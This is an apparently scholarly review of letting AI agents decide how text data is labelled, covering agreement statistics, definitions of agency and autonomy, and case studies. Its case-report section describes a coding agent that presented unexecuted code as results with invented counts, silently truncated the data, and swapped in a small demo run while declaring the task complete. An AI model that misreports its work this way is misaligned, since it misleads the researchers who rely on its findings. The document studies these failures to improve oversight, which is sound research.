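# Agentic AI with limited human supervision, and the risks of letting agents decide how data are labelled

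## Background: what labelling data involves and what changes when an agent does it

Annotation, or labelling, means assigning labels to items such as texts, images or records so that people can count them, analyse them or use them to train software. For a long time, trained coders, students or online workers did nearly all of this by hand, reading each item and picking a label from a list. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of it for a small fraction of the cost. Definitions of "agentic" vary, but here an agentic AI system, or agent, is one that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions and tools with limited human supervision, meaning that people do little to direct, check, stop or correct it. An agent told to label data may also decide what the labels mean, which method assigns them and what the final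 report includes.

Social scientists base findings on labels, and errors in the labels can distort those findings. AI developers also depend on labels. The review *Transforming Data Annotation with AI Agents* (2025) explains that supervised learning needs labelled data because the model learns from examples that already have answers. Developers then evaluate the trained model by comparing its answers with further labels. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) warn in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* that data from a carelessly designed task can end up determining which model is judged better and which answers are rewarded in training.

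### Two newspapers, 2,000 articles

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 news articles from two newspapers and wants to know whether one paper is more hostile to immigration than the other. The researcher plans to label each article's stance and compare the totals.

In Estonia, Mets, Karjus and colleagues carried out a real study much like this one (*Automated stance detection in complex topics and small languages*, 2023). They compared a mainstream media group, Ekspress Grupp, with a right-wing populist portal, Uued Uudised, over about seven years. Ekspress Grupp supplied its own articles because it wanted to know how neutral its coverage was.

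Careful readers disagree about stance, so researchers usually have two people label the same sample and measure how often they match. Say two readers take 100 articles and answer one question: does this article oppose immigration? Both answer yes for 40 articles and both answer no for another 40. They split on the remaining 20, with each reader giving the lone yes ten times. Observed agreement is therefore 0.80. Some of that is luck. Each reader answered yes half the time, so two people tossing coins would match on 0.5 × 0.5 (both yes) plus 0.5 × 0.5 (both no), or 0.50 of the articles. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

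kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters most when one answer is rare. If both readers say yes to 2 articles, both say no to 88, and they disagree on 10, with each saying yes to 5 of those, they agree 90% of the time. But they would agree about 87% of the time by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.23.

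Real data show the same effect. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all PhD students, labelled texts from 14 political science studies themselves. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two annotators. In four of the studies, the three agreed on more than 85% of labels, but alpha was below 0.45.

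Kappa measures agreement and nothing else. Two readers who share the same misunderstanding will score well.

### The annotation decisions, in order

An annotation decision is any choice that shapes the labels, and the researcher faces several of them before anyone labels a single article.

Labelling starts with choosing the unit of text. A thirty-sentence article that quotes a minister who wants fewer migrants, and then a charity that wants to help them, could get one label for the whole article or one for each sentence. Mets and colleagues labelled sentences, because article lengths varied widely, longer passages could hold several stances and their software worked best on short inputs. They conceded that a lone sentence often lacks the context a reader needs. Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Text Classification of News Articles*, measured the tone of New York Times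 coverage of the economy and found benefits in using segments of articles instead of sentences.

Researchers can substantially change the headline agreement figure just by choosing different categories. The Estonian annotators rated sentences on a five-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to against, neutral and supportive, with a separate class for ambiguous sentences. When a third annotator relabelled part of the sample, kappa with each of the first two was 0.69 and 0.66, but it was 0.97 when neutral was left out. Similarly, *Framing Migration* (2025), which covers debates in the UK parliament, reports agreement between two people of 0.42 with four categories and 0.69 when the comparison covered only solidarity and anti-solidarity. The higher figures come from setting aside the difficult items, so they do not mean that anyone read more accurately.

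The codebook is the set of written definitions and rules for deciding which label an item should get. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) describes such rules as a measurement system for coders, whether human or machine. Mets and colleagues give an example of a supportive sentence in Estonian, which reports that some people criticise racism and xenophobia. They add that a reader could also take it as against, since it describes a third party's views. A codebook has to settle such cases. For one of their 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the same three people on the same texts rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

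Then the researcher picks a labelling method. A keyword method counts telltale words. A trained classifier is a smaller model that learns from examples people have labelled. An LLM can follow written instructions without such examples, and people can also read and label everything themselves. Mets and colleagues compared several of these methods using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect match. Their best trained classifier scored 0.66, and ChatGPT, working from a prompt, scored 0.65. A classifier that had learned from general positive and negative sentiment scored 0.49. People can express support for immigration in sentences with a gloomy tone, so a sentiment tool, though convenient, partly measures something other than their views on immigration.

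Anyone who uses an LLM must also choose the model and its settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how random the output is. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) argues that a model version, a prompt and a set of sampling settings together define one coder, so changing any of them amounts to using a different coder. A configuration is the full set of such choices, including the rule that turns output into labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) notes that companies may silently change the models they host, so a configuration can change without the researcher doing anything.

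The labels then need checking against reference labels, which usually come from trained people. Fang and colleagues asked an LLM to score how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2, and compared ten of its scores with those of experts. Three matched and the other seven were one point too high, so agreement (alpha) was only 0.222. The LLM's written reasons indicated that it scored too high because it was also giving credit for goals that were measurable and actionable, which are separate qualities. Revising the prompt eventually raised alpha to 0.894.

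A researcher who keeps revising a prompt until it matches a particular set of reference labels will get an inflated score on that set. The remedy is to run the final test on held-out data, meaning labelled items that nobody used while developing the method. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10–20% of the reference labels to draft prompts and 40–60% to choose between them, and holding out 20–30% for the final test.

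Three decisions remain, and they get less attention than they deserve:

- Handling of disagreement. For the immigration articles in *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (2026), pairs of annotators discussed their differences until they agreed. In *Crossing the Aisle* (2023), a study of partisan news, a third annotator settled conflicts. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately left disagreements standing, because they wanted to study them.
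- Exclusions. Mets and colleagues started with 8,000 sentences and kept 7,345 after removing off-topic, repetitive and very long ones. They also left ambiguous sentences out of the classifier's training.
- Reporting. The researcher decides which of these choices, and which failed attempts, readers get to see. A provenance record, which lists the data, model, prompt, code and decisions behind a result, lets someone else retrace the work.

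Once the articles are labelled, the researcher can compare the newspapers. Perhaps 30% of one newspaper's articles oppose immigration, against 25% of the other's. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the newspapers did not differ. By convention, many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference, so about one in twenty comparisons between newspapers that do not differ will appear to show a difference by chance. Such a result is a false positive, and missing a real difference is a false negative. The terms also apply to individual labels. Marking a neutral article as hostile is a false positive, and missing a hostile one is a false negative.

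### Who makes each decision

The table shows three ways to label the 2,000 articles. An LLM annotator is a large language model that labels each item using a prompt and method that someone else has set. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, reads files and writes and runs code.

| Annotation decision | Human coders | LLM annotator under a fixed prompt | Coding agent told only "measure the stance of these articles" |
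|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of text | Researcher | Researcher | Agent |
| Categories | Researcher | Researcher | Agent |
| Codebook | Researcher, often after questions from coders | Researcher, who puts it in the prompt | Agent, if it writes one |
| Labelling method | Researcher | Researcher | Agent |
| Model and settings | Not applicable | Researcher, though the provider may alter the model | Agent, within the limits of its software |
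| Checks against reference labels | Researcher | Researcher | Agent, which may have no reference labels |
| Handling of disagreement | Researcher sets the rule; coders apply it | Researcher | Agent |
| Exclusions | Researcher, with advice from coders | Researcher | Agent |
| Reporting | Researcher | Researcher | Agent drafts; researcher may edit |

The column for human coders simplifies what happens in practice. Zhu and Rzeszotarski observe that annotators keep some freedom in how they apply even a meticulous manual, and that researchers easily blame them for faults in the task's design. *Crossing the Aisle* shows one way to manage this. Its researchers trained the annotators for two weeks, met each of them weekly and revised the guidelines whenever a rule proved ambiguous.

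An LLM annotator has less room for judgement, and recent models exercise that judgement about as well as people do. In the seven tasks where Nakamura and colleagues agreed most, their average agreement score (alpha) was 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the seven harder tasks, the human average fell to 0.28, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The three people had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have been harder to match. Models are also cheaper. Haman found that several of the best could label 50,000 short posts for a few dollars, and the top low-cost models matched 97–99% of his reference labels. But his test set included only posts on which all three leading models had agreed, which excludes most borderline cases.

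So picking a label under rules that someone else has written is no longer the main difficulty. The difficulty in the coding agent's column is different, because the rules themselves are not fixed.

That column is an extreme case. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes researchers who hand over a folder of data with a detailed design, and others who ask only for "something interesting". Between these extremes, people delegate some decisions and keep others. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of the instruction files that software projects write for their agents, is an example. One Claude model proposed categories from 350 documents and a stronger one merged them. The researchers tested the merged categories for gaps on 80 unseen documents, revised them and finalised a codebook with 48 possible values. To measure reliability, they compared the labels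 that three models gave to the same 2,151 statements. Agreement of that kind can show that a codebook gives repeatable labels, but not whether its categories were the right ones.

### How an agent works through the task

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describe a very similar cycle. The model receives a request, plans a step and calls a tool, for instance to open a file or run a script. It then reads the result, revises the plan and repeats these steps until it reports back. A run is one complete attempt, from request to report.

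Given the 2,000 articles, an agent might open a few files and write a script that scores each article with a keyword list. The script returns "neutral" for 1,700 of them. The agent reads a dozen, notices that the list misses indirect criticism and writes an LLM prompt with three categories instead. It looks over 20 of the new labels and finds them plausible. It drops 60 articles that its script could not read, then produces a chart and a one-page summary. The agent has made nearly every decision in the table, and the summary may mention only a few of them. It also chose its final method after seeing results from an earlier one, which an ordinary p-value does not allow for. *Inference after coding agents* points out that agents generally look at the data before choosing which analysis to report.

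The agent also decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a basic loop in which Claude works until it judges that it has finished or needs more context. Such a loop does not require a codebook, reference labels or a second opinion.

Any requirement of that sort has to come from the person's instructions or from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, permissions, memory, logs and stopping points. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the LLM as the raw model, the agent as a loop that uses the model together with tools and feedback, and the harness as what manages that loop. Developers can set limits in the harness, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists control over tools, permissions and costs. A permission rule can stop an agent from deleting a file, but it does not test whether "neutral" was a sensible category. To test that,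 someone would have to add a checkpoint before labelling starts, where the agent must stop until a person or a rule lets it continue.

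## Conceptual work: what makes a system agentic

A coding agent that picks its own method and a model that follows a fixed prompt can both label 2,000 articles. Calling only the coding agent "agentic" requires a definition, and published definitions use different criteria: how hard the goal is, who directs the steps, how little people supervise the work, or how many models take part. Only some of these criteria matter much for annotation.

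### Degrees of "agenticness"

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper from OpenAI, define "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adapt and achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. They break it into four components:

- Goal complexity: how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve.
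- Environmental complexity: how varied the settings are in which it can succeed, including the number of tools, people and subject areas and the length of time.
- Adaptability: how well it copes with the unexpected.
- Independent execution: how reliably it reaches its goals without people stepping in.

In one of their examples, a system that can answer analytical questions about law and programming pursues more complex goals than a text classifier that can only sort the same questions into "law" and "programming". The example works because sorting is easy, but labelling stance can be hard for people, as the low agreement in half of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks showed. A model that labels stance under a fixed prompt is still only filling in labels, so difficulty alone does not separate an LLM annotator from an agent.

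*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) keeps the idea of degrees but adds an entry test. To count as an agent, a system must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue a goal through several planned steps, and keep track of its situation from one interaction to the next. Basic classifiers fail this test, as do models that process each input with no memory of earlier ones, such as an LLM that labels 50,000 posts one at a time. Bent then grades the systems that pass on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (roughly, memory and consistency over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner passes, with an intermediate grade for autonomy.

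Shavit and colleagues also sort the people behind an agent into three roles. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds the product around it, including its standing instructions, tools and interface. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. An organisation may hold more than one role or share a role with others. In their example, a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have not let the assistant spend money, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

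The 60 unreadable articles that the agent dropped in the newspaper example raise the same problem. The developer could have trained the model to mention exclusions, the deployer could have built a log of them into the software, and the researcher could have asked for a list. Shavit and colleagues do not divide responsibility in advance. For an agent that diagnoses illness, they suggest that more responsibility may fall on the user if the user is a hospital doctor, and more on the deployer if the product is a consumer app. By that reasoning, a trained researcher who hands the whole method to an agent would probably carry more of the responsibility than a member of the public using a stance-scoring app.

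### Who directs the steps

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by what controls the process. In a workflow, LLMs and tools follow a path a programmer has written in code, while in an agent, the LLM directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", so a pipeline can be agentic in this sense without containing an agent.

Several labelling designs that sound like agents are workflows by this definition. One is voting, where code runs the same task several times and combines the answers. Another is the "evaluator-optimizer" loop, in which one model call writes something and another criticises it, round after round. A programmer could build a prompt-improving system this way, but the models could not decide whether to use a prompt at all.

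OpenAI's more recent wording is looser, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to measure Bent's five dimensions, quotes it alongside Anthropic's. A model that works through 50,000 posts overnight under a fixed prompt arguably meets OpenAI's definition.

Governments have not agreed on a definition of agentic AI either. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven definitions from public bodies, legal scholars and industry, and found no binding legal definition in wide use. The EU AI Act does not define agentic AI but covers it under AI systems, which operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several sub-agents. A European Commission report also describes a multi-agent system, in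 which each agent does one subtask. New Zealand's business ministry instead describes a system that performs tasks by "designing its workflow and using available tools". Singapore issued a framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says the framework covers agents that independently plan, reason and act to achieve a user's objectives.

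Osmond and Jego rightly reject using the presence of multiple agents to decide whether a system is agentic. A single model that works in a loop and can write to a live database can do a great deal, while several models that only exchange messages may do very little. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which draws on 21 scholarly works, treats coordination with other agents as one attribute among several.

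Their objection to New Zealand's wording is less convincing. They argue that a model does not consciously design a workflow but produces text that ordinary code turns into tool calls. That is a fair description of the mechanism. But when the agent in the newspaper example swapped its keyword list for a prompt, the change came from the model's output, and neither the researcher nor the programmer who wrote the surrounding software chose it. Of the definitions Osmond and Jego compare, New Zealand's comes closest to describing this.

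### How far people stand back

Scales of autonomy are much older than LLMs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely, and to the later levels of driving automation.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with one agent that has the same model, tools and request at each level. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

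| User's role | Who plans the work | Who picks the data | When the agent involves the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User | User | At every step; the agent only helps and suggests |
| 2. Collaborator | Agent drafts a plan, user edits it | User, who keeps the data analysis | Often; the user can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Agent, revising after the user's comments | Agent, once the user has reviewed its research questions | To ask for expertise and preferences |
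| 4. Approver | Agent; the user only sees the plan | Agent | When it is stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off |
| 5. Observer | Agent | Agent | Never; the user can read logs and switch it off |

In the example for the approver level, the agent asks the user for login details and for an access key to an analysis tool. If the user has no key, it changes the analysis to avoid the tool. It also asks whether a casual report with bullet points is acceptable. It does not ask which dataset to use, so the user approves several things but not the choice that most affects the answer.

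Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, because an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. They also worry that bored users will approve whatever they are shown. Both problems seem likely to be worse in annotation, where merging two categories looks routine.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the levels of driving automation instead. At A.0, a system acts only as a person directs. At A.1 it can carry out a single task, and at A.2 a range of tasks, while someone stays ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything, but only in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything with no oversight. They advise against A.5 unless the system's impact is fully contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly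 aligned with what people want.

Levels on one scale do not match those on another neatly, so a reader learns little from a report that an agent ran "at level 3" unless it also names the scale. When researchers compiling an index of AI agents matched the two scales, they equated A.3 with Feng and colleagues' level 2, the collaborator, although relying on a person for critical determinations sounds at least as close to level 3, the consultant. The word "consultant" also refers to the human in Feng and colleagues' scale but to the AI in a scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce.

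### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is how much a system does without human involvement, and capability is how well it does the task. Feng and colleagues stress that the two can be set separately, so a designer can require a highly capable agent to ask before every action or let a weak one run unattended on simple work. Haman's low-cost models, for example, labelled posts very well but had no influence over the categories.

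Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate both AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3. AlphaGo has complete mastery of one board game, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet could work across many subjects and operate a computer. They capture such differences on separate scales for generality, goal complexity and "efficacy", meaning how much a system can affect its surroundings. They also point out that the same model can have a very different profile once someone gives it tools.

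Autonomy and capability are harder to separate when measuring them. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a required score, a standby user gives it a little help, then more, until it succeeds. The less help it needs, the higher its autonomy level. But an agent with a better model would need less help, even if its designers had built it to consult the user constantly. The test usefully measures how much supervision an agent could do without, but not how much its design gives it.

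Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent's tools can limit its agency. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. An LLM annotator working through a large archive overnight is similar.

### Four ways to build a labelling system

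Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a practical rule for deciding which products to document. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30. A product had to meet all four of these agency criteria, along with others about its impact and availability:

- Autonomy: it makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user, at A.3 or above on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.
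- Goal complexity: it accepts a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself.
- Environmental interaction: it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
- Generality: it handles under-specified instructions and adapts to new tasks, so a single narrow function is not enough.

Staufer and colleagues applied these tests using public documents and, where possible, demonstrations, without running experiments on the products. The tests are still more concrete than most definitions, and they can sort labelling systems as well. Consider four ways to label the newspaper articles:

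- Fixed prompt: the researcher writes a prompt, and one model returns a label for each article.
- Fixed pipeline: code sends each article to three models, takes the majority label and passes three-way splits to a fourth model.
- Prompt rewriter: an agent labels a sample, compares it with reference labels and rewrites the prompt. A person reviews each new version.
- Method chooser: a coding agent receives the articles and the instruction "measure the stance of these articles".

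| Test | Fixed prompt | Fixed pipeline | Prompt rewriter | Method chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index: consequential decisions without continuous input | No | No | Yes, between reviews | Yes |
| Index: three or more tool calls by itself | No | No; the code makes every call | Yes | Yes |
| Index: write access | No | No; the code saves the labels | Yes, to the prompt | Yes |
| Index: choice of tools | No | No | Little or none | Yes |
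| Index: vague instructions and new tasks | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bent's entry test | Fails | Fails | Probably passes | Passes |
| Anthropic's distinction | Neither | Workflow | Workflow or agent, depending on who controls the loop | Agent |
| European Commission's multi-agent test | Fails | Arguably passes | Fails if it works alone | Fails if it works alone |
| Who chooses the method | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher, except for the prompt's wording | Agent |

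The number of models in a system is a poor guide to who controls the labelling. Adding models can change how accurate the labels are without changing who is in charge of them. The fixed pipeline uses four models, and none of them can change a category, drop an article or add a check. The method chooser can do all three, though it may be a single model. The census of instruction files described earlier also used several models, and its researchers kept control of the codebook.

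Whether the prompt rewriter counts as an agent depends on the definition. It easily passes the tool-call test, since running a prompt, opening the mismatches and saving a revision takes three calls. It fails on generality because it does only one job. Under Anthropic's distinction, it is a workflow if code sets the steps in each round and an agent if the model decides which errors to study and when to stop.

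The edit can affect the labels more than any of these answers suggests. Suppose it adds the sentence "treat an article as opposed to immigration if it quotes only critics". This redefines the category, though it looks like a change of wording. A reviewer who accepts the sentence as a clarification has let the agent rewrite part of the codebook. The edit counts as one tool call, the same as opening a file, even though it might change hundreds of labels.

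### Is the word too loose to use?

Doubts about the word "agent" go back decades. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes Wooldridge and Jennings, who wrote in 1995 that the question of what an agent is embarrasses the researchers who build them. Bent quotes their warning that "agent" could become a "noise term", and gives a recent example of two papers at the same AI conference. One used "agents" for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while the other used it for systems that learned tasks such as hide and seek by trial and error, so a reader would learn very little from comparing their results for "agents".

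The confusion also affects users. Lassiter and Bent describe research by Shome and colleagues, who use the term "prompt gambling" for people's hesitation to give an agent instructions when they could not tell how far it might go.

Bent asks researchers who use the term to state which dimensions they mean and to what degree. She does not propose dropping it. She considers the objection that a loose term encourages new ideas, but answers that this one has become loose enough to hinder discussion. She concedes that nobody can force a field to change its vocabulary, and hopes researchers will adopt the dimensions because they are useful.

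Stating a system's degree of autonomy, as in "approver level, with write access and a free choice of tools", is far more informative than calling it "agentic", but the degree does not specify what the autonomy covers. One measure in Lassiter and Bent's survey divides the number of times a person intervenes by the number of steps the agent takes. If a person intervenes twice in 40 steps, the result is 2 / 40 = 0.05. The result is the same whether the person only approved the opening of two folders or supervised the annotation by stopping the agent from merging "neutral" with "against" and from discarding the longest articles.

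Osmond and Jego object to degrees of autonomy for a different reason. They regard levels of autonomy as a fallacy because, in their view, the real change comes when someone puts a model in a loop that runs tools and feeds the results back to it, and a system either has such a loop or does not. Yet their proposed definition calls for "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree, and they complain that current definitions let "Level 3" agents escape regulation. The two ideas are reasonably compatible, since the loop explains how a model comes to take many steps and the scales describe what people do while it takes them.

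Neither shows who decided what "hostile" means. Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine permissions, standing instructions and access controls, which makes sense for leaked data or deleted files. But an agent that is allowed to run Python can count keywords, train a classifier or call another model without exceeding its permissions, and these methods may give different answers about the two newspapers.

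### Who chooses the method

For annotation, the most important property of a system is whether the researcher or the agent chooses the method. A researcher who has fixed the categories, codebook, model and prompt can test them on held-out articles, estimate how often they produce errors and apply them to the rest. Someone else can obtain the prompt and repeat the work. When the agent chooses the method, the researcher can't test it until the agent has chosen, and by then the agent may already have looked at the results and may also have designed the test.

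The other properties are poor substitutes. Staufer and colleagues describe business platforms on which people set up an agent largely by hand and then let it run with nobody involved. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for instance, can reach the observer level after users have filled in a template. A company could use such an agent to tag every incoming complaint as "billing", "delivery" or "other". The agent would be highly autonomous in Feng and colleagues' sense, even though a person had chosen the categories.

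Judging an agent by its impact on the outside world can understate its risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this impact efficacy and rate it from E.0 to E.5, with Waymo's driverless cars at E.4. An agent that only saves labels to a file would probably rate E.2 or E.3, because people have to read and act on its output before anything happens. The rating is a reasonable guide to physical danger, but a regulator or university that allotted scrutiny by efficacy alone would give little to an agent that had quietly redefined what it was measuring.

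An agent's control over the method is also a matter of degree, because people can hand over some annotation decisions and keep others. The phrase "we used an agent to label the articles" could describe almost any division of these decisions. Researchers can make the division clear by listing who made each decision and whether that person or agent had already seen any results.

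## Case reports: what agents did when they chose the method of text analysis

*VIDEE* (Lee, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Code on requests much like "measure the stance of these articles". Lee and colleagues gave it 2,000 news articles and ran it ten times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Each prompt contained the location of the articles, a request and an instruction to save all intermediate results. The agent chose a method, wrote the code and reported the findings. The researchers then read the conversations and every file, and rated each run from 1 to 10 on criteria such as the soundness of the method, the correctness of the code and the readability of the report.

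| Request | Runs | Successful? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract all named entities | 1 | Yes | 8.25 |
| Who are the most mentioned people? | 1 | Yes | 8.8 |
| What topics dominate the coverage? | 1 | No | 7.6 |
| How do the news sources differ in their priorities? | 1 | No | 3.8 |
| Measure the sentiment of sentences about each major entity | 3 | No | 7.7, 6.7, 5.5 |
| Analyse media bias | 3 | No | 4.3, 3.1, 6.3 |

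Named entities are people, places and organisations that a text mentions by name. Standard tools can find them, and the first two requests averaged about 8.5. The request to compare news sources, the closest to the two-newspaper example, scored 3.8, and the three attempts to analyse media bias averaged 4.6. The agent had to decide what "priorities" and "bias" meant, because nobody had told it. The last two requests also needed a pipeline, a series of steps in which each uses the output of the one before.

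Lee and colleagues treat the ratings as a way to track variation, not as a robust measurement. That is wise, because the highest-scoring of the six pipeline runs, at 7.7, reported numbers that the agent had made up. What went wrong in each run is more informative than the scores. Lee and colleagues also had a reason to look hard for failures, because they were building a system that lets people steer such agents.

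### Failures that a reader of the report could see

The agent always presented its method and results as definitive. There are many ways to find the topics in a collection of articles, and they can give different results, but the agent mentioned no alternatives or limitations. A reader who knows the field would notice the omission, but a newcomer might accept the results as definitive.

In the pipeline runs, by contrast, the agent tended to apply several methods at once. It had no framework connecting them and did not combine their results into one interpretation. Readers can also see this in the output, at least if they ask how the fourth chart relates to the first.

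### Failures that only the files and logs showed

The agent compared the news sources by assuming a set of topics and counting keywords it had written into its script for each one. Topic modelling, the usual alternative, finds groups of words that tend to occur together, so it can identify subjects that nobody listed. A subject missing from a fixed list cannot appear among a newspaper's priorities, however often the newspaper covers it. A chart of the results would look much the same with either method.

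In three of the six pipeline runs, the agent wrote code, did not execute it and presented findings as if it had. One status report gave invented counts of 156 mentions of Anthony Fauci and 132 of Kamala Harris. The counts were plausible and precise, and a reader could discover that they were invented only by looking for the output they should have come from.

Another run lost most of the data. The agent joined the 2,000 articles into one text and cut it off at a million characters before searching for names, which left about 500 to 700 articles. If the file had grouped the articles by newspaper, some newspapers could have disappeared from the analysis.

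In the most elaborate failure, the agent drafted demonstration scripts and progress summaries while it waited for a slow job, until the conversation exceeded the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It then substituted the output of a demonstration on 50 articles, 2.5% of the collection, for the full analysis and declared the task complete.

The agent fixed every error that stopped its scripts. A crash produces an error message that the agent can react to, but a truncated text or a poor list of keywords does not. In one media-bias run, there were not even files to audit, because the agent explored the data but saved neither the intermediate results nor its findings, despite the instruction to do so.

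When Lee and colleagues repeated a request, the agent built three fundamentally different pipelines, with different tools and measures. No single run could have revealed this, however complete its files, and each pipeline might look reasonable alone. Experiments that give the same question to many agents can measure how much such choices change the answer.

### What a keyword shortcut can cost

Lee and colleagues did not measure how much the agent's keyword list distorted its results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) provides a useful comparison from software research, although the researchers set up the keyword rules themselves. They wanted to know whether each of 5,303 commits, or saved sets of changes to software, had altered earlier code to fix a defect, improve something that already worked, add or adapt a feature, or prevent future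 problems.

Their rules were fairly careful. They matched standard prefixes such as "fix:" first and then tried 86 search patterns in a fixed order. An agent's improvised list would probably be cruder. One of the researchers also labelled 618 of the commits by hand, without seeing the automatic labels.

| Labelling method | Kappa against the 618 human labels |
|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.38 |
| Each of three LLMs | 0.69 to 0.71 |
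| The three LLMs' labels combined | 0.71 to 0.72 |

Two people who labelled the same 100 commits agreed at 0.68, so the LLMs did about as well as a second person would. The LLMs had seen the code changes as well as the commit messages, but they did no worse with the messages alone, so the extra information does not explain their lead. Using keywords would have saved little money, because labelling all the commits with all three models cost about $47.

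The keyword rules also overcounted defect fixes. They labelled 584 commits as defect fixes where all three LLMs agreed on another label, either an improvement or a new feature. One of these commits had a message that began with "fix:" but described an update to the code's style. The rules made the opposite error 57 times.

An error of this kind can create a false finding. According to the keyword rules, people and agents later changed code by Devin, an autonomous coding agent, for different reasons than they changed human code (p < 0.001). That difference did not appear with any of the LLM methods or in the human labels. An agent's keyword list could easily produce a false difference between two newspapers in the same way, if one paper's house style used more of the listed words.

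### Do newer models still do this?

Lee and colleagues' runs are good evidence that these failures can happen and, because the files survive, of how they happened, but they are poor evidence of how often they happen. Three of the six runs had unexecuted code. Even if those six had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would stretch from about 12% to 88%, and they were actually two requests tried three times each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also several generations old, so little can be inferred from its failures about how often current models would repeat them.

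A case from May 2026 suggests that some failures have become less likely and others have not. In *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, Frailey (2026) reused survey data that Adam Kucharski had designed as a trap, in which every "country" gave identical answers. Kucharski had found that Microsoft's Copilot described national differences anyway. When Frailey replaced the country names with numbers, Copilot still reported differences and even gave the numbered countries real flags. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and ran scripts, reported that the answers were identical and suggested that the data might be a test.

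Frailey then had Claude generate 1,000 distinct answers, with country numbers assigned at random, and asked for a new analysis. Claude produced charts and described "real but moderate" differences between the countries, though the differences were due only to chance. Claude had run its code on the data, so checking for invented numbers would not have caught the error. A better check is to shuffle the country numbers many times and see how large the gaps get by chance. Rahman and colleagues did a similar check, with 500 shuffles, when comparing how long agent and human code survived.

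The behaviour behind the 50-article substitution may persist in newer models. Anthropic warns in its guidance on long-running tasks that current models can show "agentic laziness" and sometimes finish only part of a complex job.

### When a person chooses the labelling method

In February 2026, the economist Scott Cunningham described in *Claude Code Part 14* a project in which he made the main decisions himself. He wanted to repeat a 2022 PNAS study by Card and colleagues on 140 years of American political speeches about immigration. Card's team had trained a classifier, RoBERTa, on 7,626 human annotations and used it to label about 305,000 speech segments as for immigration, against it or neutral. Cunningham kept their categories and chose a cheap LLM, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, to label the same segments without training examples.

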